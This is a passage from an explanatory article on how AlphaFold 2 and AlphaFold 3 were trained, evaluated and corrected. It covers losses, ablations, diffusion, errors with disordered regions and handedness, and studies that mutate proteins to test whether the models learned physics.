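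The network took about a minute on a single graphics processor of the time for a protein of 384 amino acids and about two hours for one of 2,500, not counting the database search. DeepMind trained five versions of the network with different random seeds, some with templates and some without. For each protein, it ran all five and kept the prediction with the highest estimated accuracy.

### The main objective

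A formula that compares a predicted protein structure with the true one has to ignore differences that don't affect the shape. Suppose a prediction has the right shape but is turned by 90°. An atom 20 Å from the axis of rotation is then 28 Å from its true coordinates. Comparing only the distances between atoms avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which has the same distances. The mirror image is wrong because real proteins are built from amino acids of one handedness.

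AlphaFold 2's main objective is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. A frame is the position and orientation of one amino acid's triangle. FAPE asks where each atom lies as measured from each frame, and compares the answer with the true structure:

FAPE = (1/Z) × average over all i and j of min(d, ‖Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − Tᵢ*⁻¹xⱼ*‖)

Here xⱼ is the predicted position of atom j, Tᵢ is the predicted frame of amino acid i, and Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ is the atom's position measured from that frame. The stars mark the same quantities in the true structure, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. Errors larger than the clamp, d, count as d, and dividing by the scale, Z, removes the units. Both d and Z are 10 Å in the paper's supplement, so the loss runs from 0 to 1.

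In a toy case with four errors of 1, 2, 4 and 25 Å, the clamp cuts the 25 to 10, so the average is (1 + 2 + 4 + 10)/4 = 4.25 Å, and dividing by 10 Å gives a loss of 0.425. Without the clamp, the average would be 8 Å, and the root mean square, which RMSD uses, would be 12.7 Å, nearly all of it due to the 25 Å error. With the clamp, reducing the 4 Å error to 1 Å lowers the loss to 0.35, but reducing the 25 Å error to 12 Å changes nothing, so training concentrates on parts that are already roughly right.

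The clamp can remove the gradient needed to correct large errors. Suppose a protein's two halves are each predicted perfectly, but one is far from where it should be relative to the other. Every error between the halves is at the clamp's limit, so small movements don't change the loss. Hayduk notes that training removes the clamp for the backbone in 10% of batches, which restores a gradient in such cases.

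FAPE also depends heavily on orientation. If the network turns one amino acid by 10° without moving it, an atom 20 Å away appears 3.5 Å out of place when measured from that amino acid. The backbone triangle fixes the direction in which a side chain points, so this sensitivity to orientation pushes training towards side chains that meet the right neighbours. Unlike a comparison of distances, FAPE also changes when a structure is reflected. *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025) calls this an advantage, but also reports that errors in bond angles can make FAPE hard to optimise smoothly, and that AlphaFold 2 has extra losses partly for this reason.

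### The auxiliary losses

The training procedure computes FAPE on the backbone after each of the structure module's eight rounds, and on all the atoms after the last one. Scoring every round pushes the early ones to produce reasonable structures too. The full objective adds several other losses to FAPE:

- **Angles.** This loss compares the predicted backbone and side-chain angles with the true ones.
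- **Distances.** From the pair table alone, the network must predict which of 64 ranges each distance falls into, much as AlphaFold 1 did. The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the correct range.
- **Hidden amino acids.** The procedure hides or alters some of the amino acids in the MSA, and the network must restore them. If position 12 is hidden and position 57 has a small amino acid, a network that has picked up the link between them can guess that position 12 has a large one.
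- **Confidence.** The network must predict how accurate its own structure is at each amino acid. During training, the true structure is available, so the code can calculate the right answer.
- **Resolved atoms.** Experiments often fail to locate loose ends and flexible loops. In the later stage of training, the network must predict which atoms the experimenters could see.
- **Violations.** Also in the later stage, this loss penalises impossible bond lengths, impossible angles between neighbouring amino acids, and atoms that overlap.

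Earlier researchers, such as Marks and colleagues, had to choose a statistical formula to find relationships in protein sequences. Jumper and colleagues wrote no such formula into AlphaFold 2, and instead used the loss for hidden amino acids to encourage the network to find the relationships itself.

### The training recipe

The examples were PDB structures released by 30 April 2018. Some protein families appear in the archive hundreds of times, so the team grouped similar sequences and sampled each member of a large group less often. They also cut every example to a stretch of 256 amino acids, because longer stretches need far more memory.

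Training ran on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, with one example on each core, and the procedure adjusted the weights after every 128 examples. The first stage took about a week and used about 10 million examples, or roughly 78,000 adjustments. The second stage took about four days and used smaller adjustments and stretches of 384 amino acids. The finished network still works on much longer proteins. After the contest, the team ran it on one of the targets, a single chain of 2,180 amino acids with no known relative in the PDB, and it correctly predicted how the parts fit together.

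Training also used proteins whose structures nobody had determined, through a method called self-distillation. The team first trained a network as described and had it predict structures for 355,993 sequences, then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the confident parts of these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

Two precautions helped the second network learn from the first network's predictions rather than simply copy its errors. The team discarded predictions with low estimated accuracy and made the second network's task harder. The first network predicted each structure from the full MSA and the whole sequence, whereas the second had to reproduce it from a random sample of the MSA and a cut-out stretch of the sequence. The second network thus got practice at reaching good structures from poor evidence, on many more kinds of protein than the PDB contains.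 According to Jumper and colleagues, this improved accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone already gave high accuracy.

Researchers outside DeepMind later trained OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, on 44 graphics processors, using the schedule from the AlphaFold 2 paper's supplement. They did not repeat every step, because they used AlphaFold itself to predict the structures for self-distillation.

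### Two lists

People wrote these parts of AlphaFold 2:

- the searches that collect related sequences and templates;
- the two tables and the 48 blocks, including the rule that entries forming a triangle exchange information;
- the rigid triangles, the standard bond lengths and the calculations that make the structure module work the same way however the protein is turned;
- FAPE, the auxiliary losses and the relative importance of each;
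- the choice of training examples and the training schedule;
- the Amber force formulas for the final tidying.

Training supplied these:

- which patterns in an MSA indicate that two amino acids are close;
- how strongly two sides of a triangle should affect the third;
- how far to move and turn each amino acid in each round;
- how side chains pack together and where hydrogen bonds form;
- how much confidence to attach to each part of a prediction.

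Hydrogen bonds show the difference from Rosetta most clearly. Rosetta's energy function has a term for them, which people designed and weighted. AlphaFold 2's network has no such term and doesn't output hydrogen atoms, yet it puts the heavier atoms in the right places for hydrogen bonds to form. The structures in the PDB are full of these bonds, so misplacing the atoms on either side of one worsens the network's FAPE score.

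The written part of AlphaFold 2 covers bond lengths, overlaps between atoms and the geometry of three-dimensional space, so Hayduk goes too far in writing that the system "skipped the physics entirely". The designers left out any formula for the energy that determines which overall shape a protein takes, which Rosetta's developers had found the hardest part to get right.

### How much each part contributed

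In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2 without various parts and tested the results on the contest proteins and on 2,261 newer PDB chains. They also reran the finished system with less input or fewer steps. The table combines their findings with AlQuraishi's reading of the published charts.

| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
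|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Considerably lower |
| One of the two kinds of triangle calculation | Still high, but lower than with both |
| The structure module's attention in 3D | Almost unchanged |
| Recycling | Lower, though accounts differ on how much |
| Both 3D attention and recycling | Much lower |
| The loss for hidden amino acids | Much lower for proteins with few related sequences |
| The largest sequence database (BFD) | 0.4 GDT lower |
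| Another large database (MGnify) | 0.7 GDT lower |
| Both databases | 6.1 GDT lower |
| Averaging over repeated runs | Almost unchanged |
| Final tidying with Amber | Unchanged |

Removing one database lowers the average score by 0.4 points and removing the other lowers it by 0.7, but removing both lowers it by 6.1. The databases contain many of the same protein families, so either can substitute for the other. Scores for most proteins barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

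The same kind of overlap explains the result that most surprised AlQuraishi. Many researchers had expected the structure module's 3D attention to be the key to AlphaFold 2, but accuracy hardly fell without it. He pointed out that this holds only while recycling remains, because both let the network refine a structure repeatedly. He also thought that removing recycling alone made little difference, but this is doubtful. Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy, and a reader replied to AlQuraishi's post that the charts show a large drop without it.

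No single invention accounts for AlphaFold 2's accuracy. If removing a part barely lowers accuracy, that shows only that the remaining parts can make up for its absence, not that the part is useless.

### The results

At the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. These errors were measured on 87 protein domains, using a form of RMSD that leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids. This stops a few loose chain ends or experimental errors from dominating the score, although it can sometimes hide a real mistake. With side chains included, the median error was 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best method. AlphaFold 2's median GDT over all the targets was 92.4.

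AlphaFold 2's lead over the runner-up is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for median backbone error is 0.85 to 1.16 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.7 to 4.0 Å for the runner-up.

The contest's 87 domains were a small sample, so the team also tested AlphaFold 2 on structures added to the PDB after the training cutoff. For 3,144 chains with no close relative among the older structures, the median error was 1.46 Å. This test was less strict than CASP because DeepMind ran it itself on structures that were already public. But it was harder in another way because it scored whole chains, where a small error in the angle between two domains can put one far out of place. CASP avoids this by scoring domains separately.

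### Knowing when a prediction is good

A biologist can't tell from a median how accurate the prediction for a particular protein is. AlphaFold 2 therefore estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid, using a score called pLDDT that runs from 0 to 100. UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* explains that pLDDT estimates how well the predicted distances from that amino acid to its neighbours within 15 Å will match the true distances.

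Jumper and colleagues compared this estimate with the measured score on 10,795 newer chains. The best-fit line was measured score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17. An average pLDDT of 90 corresponds to a measured score of about 89, and one of 50 to about 49, so the estimates are nearly right on average. They are less accurate for individual chains. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in accuracy between chains.

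DeepMind (2021) advises users to treat regions that score below 50 only as a sign that those parts of the protein may have no fixed shape. Because pLDDT concerns only nearby distances, two domains can both score above 90 even if they are wrongly arranged relative to each other. AlphaFold 2 provides a separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, for judging their arrangement. It gives an expected position error for every pair of amino acids.

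One cause of poor predictions is a shortage of related sequences. Accuracy falls substantially when the MSA has fewer than about 30 sequences at a typical position, after adjusting for near-duplicates. Beyond about 100, more sequences bring only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suggest this may be because the network needs the MSA to find the rough shape but not to refine it.

AlQuraishi suspects that when there are few related sequences, the later blocks apply general knowledge of protein physics that the network learned in training. He says this is speculation, and the drop in accuracy with fewer than 30 sequences shows that any such knowledge can't fully replace the evolutionary evidence. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly by altering proteins and checking whether the predictions change as physics requires.

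AlphaFold 2 also does much worse on chains that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins, because it receives one chain at a time and has no information about the partner. It does better when the partner is an identical copy, and has correctly predicted chains that wrap tightly around copies of themselves.

### Why learning suited this problem

By 2021, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, and the PDB made them available in a standard form. Few scientific fields have so many careful measurements of the same kind.

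A computer can also score a predicted structure in a fraction of a second, without human judgment, because a structure is a list of coordinates. FAPE is a close proxy for what biologists want, since a structure with a very low FAPE can hardly be wrong in ways that matter to them.

CASP is a blind contest held every two years, so developers cannot fit their methods to its answers in advance. Developers who test repeatedly on the same data tend to choose whatever happens to work on it, even when they mean to be careful. CASP let the field tell real progress from this kind of overfitting.

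The other kind of data was the related sequences in the MSA, which were produced by evolution. Sequencing is far cheaper than determining a structure, so there are billions of sequences to compare.

Other groups had all of these advantages too. They could download the same archive and enter the same contest, and several used the sequence database that DeepMind had built. More structures don't explain the improvement over AlphaFold 1 either, since AlphaFold 2 trained only on structures released by April 2018, the year AlphaFold 1 competed. The remaining differences are mostly in what people wrote, which includes the architecture, the objective and the training recipe. AlQuraishi estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six more years to reach the same level. He attributed DeepMind's lead more to ideas and software engineering than to computing power.

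### The structure most likely to be in the archive

The training examples also determine what AlphaFold 2's output means. Jumper and colleagues write that they trained it to give the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". Anfinsen's hypothesis defines the correct structure differently, as the one with the lowest free energy, though the two are the same for most proteins in the PDB.

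The result of a folding simulation depends on conditions such as temperature and which other molecules are present. AlphaFold 2 takes none of these as input. Its 192 intermediate structures are stages of a calculation. They can look like a film of a protein folding, but training did not reward the network for matching the path a real chain takes.

Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. An accurate simulation without the haem would show the chain failing to reach its normal shape. AlphaFold 2 isn't given the haem either, but it can still predict the folded shape accurately because it was trained on structures of such proteins that experimenters determined with the haem in place.

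## AlphaFold 3: correcting a learned program through its data

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, but proteins often work by binding to other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. In 2024, Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions fit together. The user enters the sequences and, for each small molecule, a line of text describing its chemical bonds. The program outputs positions for all the atoms except hydrogen.

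Many of the hand-written parts of AlphaFold 2 made sense only for proteins. A drug, for instance, has no backbone to represent as rigid triangles. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe a design that drops most of these parts instead of adding equivalents for every other kind of molecule:

- The network outputs raw atom coordinates, without the triangles or the side-chain angles.
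- Training no longer includes losses for impossible bonds and overlapping atoms, which had needed careful tuning in AlphaFold 2.
- No written calculation makes the network treat a rotated molecule the same way. The program turns and shifts structures at random instead, so the network has to learn to handle any orientation.
- The MSA passes through 4 simpler blocks instead of 48. After that, the network relies mainly on the pair table, which goes through 48 blocks much like AlphaFold 2's.

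Earlier ablations of AlphaFold 2's structure module had given the team some evidence that this would work.

### Generating a structure from noise

AlphaFold 3 places the atoms by diffusion, a method that many image generators also use. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a known structure and move every atom by a random amount.
2. Give the network these noisy positions, along with the information from the earlier blocks.
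3. Have the network predict the original positions.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error.

The amount of noise varies. A little noise blurs only the fine detail, so the network has to learn bond lengths and angles to undo it. A lot of noise destroys the overall shape, so the network has to learn how whole molecules fit together.

To predict a new structure, the program starts with random positions, asks the network for the true ones, moves the atoms part of the way there and repeats with less noise. Suppose an atom lies on a line, and the training structures put it at −3 Å half the time and at +3 Å the other half. If the random starting position is 4 Å, a simplified version of the process goes like this:

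| Noise level (Å) | Atom's position (Å) | Best guess at the true position (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 3.00 | |

At a noise level of 10 Å, a position of 4 Å hardly favours either answer, so the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 0.36 Å, close to the midpoint. Each step shrinks the atom's distance from the guess in proportion to the noise. The first step lowers the noise to 3 Å and so moves the atom to 0.36 + (3/10)(4 − 0.36) = 1.45 Å. The atom ends up at +3 Å; if it had started at −4 Å, it would have ended up at −3 Å. A program that had to give a single answer with the lowest expected squared error would output 0 Å, where the atom never is.

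Diffusion therefore produces a definite structure even when the network is uncertain which of several is right. Abramson and colleagues say this is why they did not need the losses that penalize impossible bonds. Different random starts can give different structures, so the team normally generated 25 candidates for each input and chose one with a hand-written formula.

The developers tested AlphaFold 3 themselves on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules attached. They used a version trained on structures released by 30 September 2019, and all the benchmark structures were released later. A prediction counts as a success if the small molecule's RMSD is under 2 Å. EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, puts the success rate at 76%. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a conventional program for fitting small molecules into proteins, even though Vina received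 information from the experimental structure. For RNA, AlphaFold 3 did worse than the 2022 CASP contest's best entry, which had help from human experts.

### Structure where there is none

Some stretches of protein, called disordered regions, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long, loose ribbons that biologists can easily recognise. When the team switched to diffusion, the new network instead produced false structure there that was compact and plausible. Google's *How we built AlphaFold 3* describes these shapes as spirals, which are common in real proteins.

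The training data did not rule out this behaviour. Experiments generally can't locate the atoms in a disordered region, so the PDB entry omits them. Abramson and colleagues show a nuclear pore complex structure that lacks positions for 1,854 amino acids. The loss can't penalise a wrong position when there is no true position to compare it with. The behaviour was therefore underspecified, like the temperature converter's output at 40 °C, and diffusion made this more visible by producing sharp detail everywhere.

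The team corrected the fault by adding structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the training data. These predictions usually show disordered regions as long loops. A network that outputs a tight spiral for such a region now has a high loss, and training adjusts the weights until it produces loops. Because the examples cover many proteins, the network can also learn which sequences tend to be disordered and apply this to new ones.

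These extra examples came from an older program, and they are not literally true, because a disordered chain moves among many shapes. The ribbon is a convention for showing that the chain has no fixed shape. When DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on its own predictions, it used only the confident parts. For AlphaFold 3, the team also wanted the network to copy how the older program handled regions where it had no confidence.

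Abramson and colleagues report that the added examples greatly reduced the invented structure. They tested disorder prediction on 151 proteins unlike those in the training set, and for one protein they show the output of a version trained without the added examples. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), a preprint, found that for single proteins AlphaFold 3's confidence scores identify disorder about as well as AlphaFold 2's. The correlation with the correct labels was 0.693, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The preprint concludes that this ability comes from the training data rather than the design. The match between the two systems is weak evidence for this plausible conclusion, because AlphaFold 3 learned from predictions by a close relative of AlphaFold 2. Comparing versions trained with and without the added examples is a more direct test.

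### What a programmer would have done

In a hand-written program, a programmer would look for the rule that folded the disordered region and add an exception. AlphaFold 3's network has no such rule, but she could add a rule outside the network that runs a separate disorder predictor and replaces every stretch it flags with a ribbon. This rule would leave other stretches unchanged, and she could remove it later.

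The written rule would be only as accurate as the disorder predictor, though. Some stretches are loose on their own but take a definite shape when they bind to a partner, and a rule based only on their own sequence would wrongly straighten them. A trained network can take the partner into account, but changing its training data may also change its predictions for unrelated proteins.

The correction was also incomplete. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* says that invented structure is quite rare but can still appear as spirals. The main sign that a spiral is invented is a low pLDDT, usually well below 50.

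Some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early in training and then declined, probably because the network was overfitting to a small number of examples, while other abilities were still improving. Abramson and colleagues corrected this partly through the data, by changing how often training drew on each data set. They also kept the version of the network with the best weighted average score across many tests. That version is a compromise, because one set of weights has to serve every kind of molecule.

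### Mirror images and overlapping atoms

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality. The two forms have the same atoms and bonds but can act differently in the body. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference shape with the correct handedness for each small molecule, but on the PoseBusters benchmark it got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% rate already reflects a penalty on faulty output. In this test, the ranking formula divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein, so a faulty candidate that would have scored 0.9 got 0.009 and lost to almost any sound one. If each of the 25 candidates independently had a 50% chance of being wrong, all of them would be wrong about once in 34 million attempts. A rate of 4.4% suggests that the errors are not independent, and that for some molecules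 the network gets nearly every candidate wrong.

An outside test found many more errors. Goddard and Croll (2026) predicted 52 antiviral drugs, including different forms of the same drug, bound to a protein from HIV. AlphaFold 3 reversed at least one centre of handedness in 27 of the 43 that have one. It also flattened cyclohexane, a puckered ring of six carbon atoms, into the shape of benzene, a different molecule. The results are on a web page, not in a reviewed paper, and many of the drugs don't target this protein. The test is not comparable with PoseBusters, but it shows that 4.4% is not a general error rate.

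AlphaFold 3 also sometimes places atoms on top of each other. In the worst cases, whole copies of a protein chain overlap. Abramson and colleagues give no overall rate, but they report that after ranking, almost all the remaining overlaps were in very large complexes, with more than 2,000 amino acids or other units and more than 100 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. EMBL-EBI gives the ranking formula for whole structures:

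score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Here ipTM and pTM are the network's own estimates, from 0 to 1, of how accurate the contacts between molecules and the overall structure are. Disorder is the fraction of the structure that looks disordered, and clash is 1 if there is serious overlap and 0 otherwise. A candidate with an ipTM of 0.85, a pTM of 0.80, a disorder of 0.1 and no clash scores 0.89. A candidate with an ipTM of 0.90, a pTM of 0.85 and the same disorder would score 0.94, but a clash reduces its score to −99.06. The disorder term is a second measure against invented structure, since it favours candidates that leave more of the chain loose.

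The clash term applies only when more than 100 atoms in a chain, or more than half of its atoms, overlap. A chain of 1,000 atoms with 90 overlapping atoms gets no penalty. If all 25 candidates have a clash, the formula still ranks one of them first.

### Data, objective or output

AlphaFold's developers have corrected their programs in three places:

| Place | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
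| Training data | Adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to AlphaFold 3's examples | Developers see the effect only after training |
| Objective | AlphaFold 2's loss for impossible bonds and overlaps | Someone has to write a formula for the fault, and a low loss doesn't rule the fault out |
| Output | AlphaFold 3's ranking penalties | The formula can only choose among the candidates |

New examples are useful when people can show what they want but can't easily define it, as with disorder. Handedness and overlaps are easy to calculate from coordinates, so a formula can detect them during training or in the output. Checking the output requires no retraining, and it works well if at least some candidates are good. For antibodies bound to their targets, AlphaFold 3's top-ranked predictions kept improving as the number of random seeds rose to 1,000. But cereblon, a protein that is open on its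 own and closes around certain drugs, was closed in all ten of the predictions without a drug that Abramson and colleagues show, so no ranking formula could have found the open shape among them.

Written rules can also act while the program is generating a structure. Boltz 2, an open-source model with a similar design, has an optional feature called steering, which applies forces to the atoms during denoising. In Goddard and Croll's test, Boltz 2 reversed handedness in 27 of 52 drugs without steering and in 3 of 50 with it. They suspect that steering corrects the geometry too late, after the network has already positioned the drug. In one case, steering also left an oxygen atom 5 Å from its proper place in a ring.

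### Newer models

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published a white paper describing IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3 for drug discovery. In one of its comparisons, reported by Goddard and Croll, AlphaFold 3 placed 42% of small molecules correctly, but only 13% after the company discarded answers with faults such as wrong handedness, bad bond lengths or overlaps. IsoDDE appeared to have no such faults. The company made these measurements itself, and the white paper contains only results, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement came from the data, the objective or checks on the output.

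Biohub (2026), a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has published much more about ESMFold2, which it released in May 2026. Training starts with a protein language model that learned to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion sequences. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 keeps that model's weights fixed and feeds its output through 48 further layers and a diffusion stage. Biohub gives September 2021 as the data cutoff.

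In Biohub's tests, ESMFold2 did slightly better than AlphaFold 3. Neurohive reports that ESMFold2 correctly predicted 50% of antibody complexes from single sequences, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with an MSA. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, so the difference could be chance. With an MSA, ESMFold2 reached 53%. Biohub also used it to design new proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36–88% of the compact designs and 15–29% of the antibody-based ones bound as intended, depending on the target. An overfitted model is less likely to succeed in such experiments than on a benchmark of known structures, though Biohub ran both.

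Outside scientists welcomed the release but had reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University asks in Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, which the first ESMFold did not predict especially well. His question matters for the atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures that Biohub released with the model, because most of the proteins in it come from poorly studied organisms in soil, oceans and elsewhere. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT sees the atlas as a supplement to the AlphaFold database, which has more than 200 million structures.

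DeepMind no longer has a dedicated AlphaFold team. The Financial Times reported the break-up in July 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* relays that DeepMind confirmed the moves and that nearly a quarter of its full-time authors on the original papers had left. A spokesperson told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many of the moves happened more than a year earlier. The database and prediction server remain available. CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph that he was not surprised, since DeepMind had met its own goal. The problems he considers unsolved include predicting how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them.

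## Altered proteins: testing what AlphaFold learned

AlphaFold learned from real proteins, whose shapes result from forces between atoms. A network could predict these shapes well by learning something equivalent to a formula for the forces, or by learning which patterns in a family of sequences go with which shapes. Either would work on proteins like those in the PDB. If a protein is deliberately damaged, however, a prediction based on forces should change, while one based on familiar patterns might not. How much of each AlphaFold learned therefore affects where users should expect it to fail.

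### Ranking shapes without related sequences

Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold 2's weights contain an approximate energy function, and that the network uses the MSA to solve the separate problem of searching for the lowest-energy shape. They propose that the related sequences in the MSA bring the network close to the right shape, and later blocks adjust that shape to lower its energy.

To test the energy function separately, they took away the MSA and supplied a finished candidate structure through the input meant for templates:

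1. Give the network a protein's sequence without any related sequences.
2. Add a candidate structure as the template, with its own sequence blanked out and all but the first atom of each side chain removed.
3. Run the network and record two of its confidence scores, pLDDT and pTM.
4. Multiply them by the TM score between the candidate and the network's output.

Step 4 matters because the network may output a different shape from the candidate, and its confidence applies to the shape it outputs. Suppose the pLDDT, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.9 and the pTM is 0.8. The candidate gets 0.68 if the output nearly matches it, with a TM score of 0.95, but only 0.36 if the output differs greatly from it, with a TM score of 0.5.

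They tried this on 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. The average rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true quality was 0.925, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Rosetta's energy function reached 0.760, and DeepAccNet, a network built to estimate the accuracy of structures, reached 0.831. With neither an MSA nor a candidate, AlphaFold 2's own predictions for these proteins were poor, with an average TM score of 0.408. It could therefore rank candidate shapes well even for proteins whose shapes it could not predict well without that help. The score also worked on proteins from the 2020 CASP contest, which were newer than the training data, and it picked out good candidates better than any method entered in the contest's category for judging predictions.

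In their commentary *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani judged the hypothesis "likely correct". The ranking test is strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 can evaluate shapes without evolutionary data, but it varies only each protein's shape, not its sequence. A true energy function should also respond correctly when the sequence changes and the shape stays the same.

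Roney and Ovchinnikov ran one such test on β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. Other researchers had already measured how every possible single amino acid change affects the enzyme's fitness. AlphaFold 2's confidence had a correlation of 0.51 with these measurements. Rosetta's hand-written energy function, which was worse than AlphaFold 2 at ranking shapes, did better here, with a correlation of 0.62 for its calculated energy changes. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that AlphaFold 2 may be less sensitive to harmful mutations because it was trained on stable structures.

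The way they set up the ranking test hinted at the same weakness. They blanked out the candidate's sequence because, in early trials, the network became overconfident in poor candidates whose sequence closely matched the protein's own.

### Wrecking a binding site

Later tests changed the sequence much more drastically. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) studied AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. All four predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule (ligand) bound to it. For AlphaFold 3, they cite a success rate of about 81% on the second version of the PoseBusters benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier program that also had to find the binding site itself.

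They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and several positively charged side chains hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch it, in three different ways:

- **Removal.** Every one became glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the attraction disappears.
- **Packing.** Every one became phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should fill the pocket.
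- **Inversion.** Each became an amino acid very unlike the original in size and polarity.

For inversion, they measured the difference between two amino acids as √[(Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²], where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and each σ is the standard deviation of those differences. Two amino acids that differ by 3 standard deviations in polarity and 4 in volume are 5 apart. Inversion replaced aspartate, which is small and charged, with tryptophan, which is large and oily. The distance between them is 4.88.

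After removal, all four programs still put ATP in its usual position. After packing, some of them shifted it, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside a pocket that 11 rings should have filled. Several predictions had overlapping atoms. After inversion, ATP stayed in the original site.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the programs might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the test on a complex that was in none of the training sets, the enzyme MEK1 bound to a drug-like inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 kept the inhibitor in nearly the same place through all three alterations. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

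The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. For unaltered complexes, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of predictions with a confidence score above 80. After the alterations, it still placed the ligand in its original position in 42 to 52% of these confident predictions, depending on the type of alteration. If the sets of confident predictions are comparable, more than half of the original placements stayed the same after the binding site was destroyed.

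### Should the ligand have left?

Masters and colleagues checked some of these cases by simulating the ligand moving in and out of the pocket. ATP was bound to normal CDK2 with a probability of 0.61. After packing or inversion the probability was 0, so the programs that kept ATP there were wrong by this standard. After removal it was still 0.42, because ATP can also bind to the protein's backbone. The removal test is therefore much weaker evidence against the programs than the other two. The team did not simulate the 285 complexes, and some of the ligands that the programs kept in place in the removal test may have belonged there.

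The simulations use Amber's hand-written force formulas, which have their own errors. Those errors hardly affect the conclusion about packing, because two atoms can't occupy the same space.

The team also tried altering the ligand instead of the protein. Glucose binds to one enzyme through hydrogen bonds, which methyl groups block. As the team added methyl groups one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 hardly moved it. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but Chai-1 seems to have reacted too early, because in their own simulations the probability that the sugar was bound was still 0.81 after the first group and fell to 0.06 only after the second.

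In another test, they replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand only partly out, and only when it had a charge of +3. In the simulations, the ligand was never in the original position when it had a positive charge. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to charge and crowding to some extent, but often too weakly.

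### Mutating up to 70% of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered whole proteins. They chose 200 that were added to the PDB after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, half of them single chains and half complexes of several chains. In each group, half had no more than 30% sequence identity with any older PDB entry.

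They replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% of each protein's amino acids, keeping the earlier changes at each new level. They picked replacements to do as much harm as possible, such as a large polar amino acid in place of a small oily one. The middle of the chain is more likely to lie in the protein's core, so they gave positions there up to ten times the weight of those at the ends. They turned templates off and compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the unmutated protein, counting a TM score of at least 0.5 as the same overall fold.

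With 40% of their amino acids mutated, single chains still had the same fold on average, and so did over 40% of the complexes. By 70%, the original fold was usually gone. The contacts between chains were much more sensitive, and by 20% mutation about half no longer matched the original prediction. When the team deleted amino acids instead, most single chains kept their fold even with 10% missing.

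Feldman and colleagues describe the predictions as invariant, which is too strong. A TM score of 0.5 allows large changes, and one protein they present as keeping its fold at 40% mutation scored only 0.568. They also suggest that AlphaFold 3 may rely heavily on memorised structures. But proteins with and without close relatives in the older archive behaved alike, so memory of similar sequences can't be the whole explanation. The network could still have learned general folds that many unrelated sequences share.

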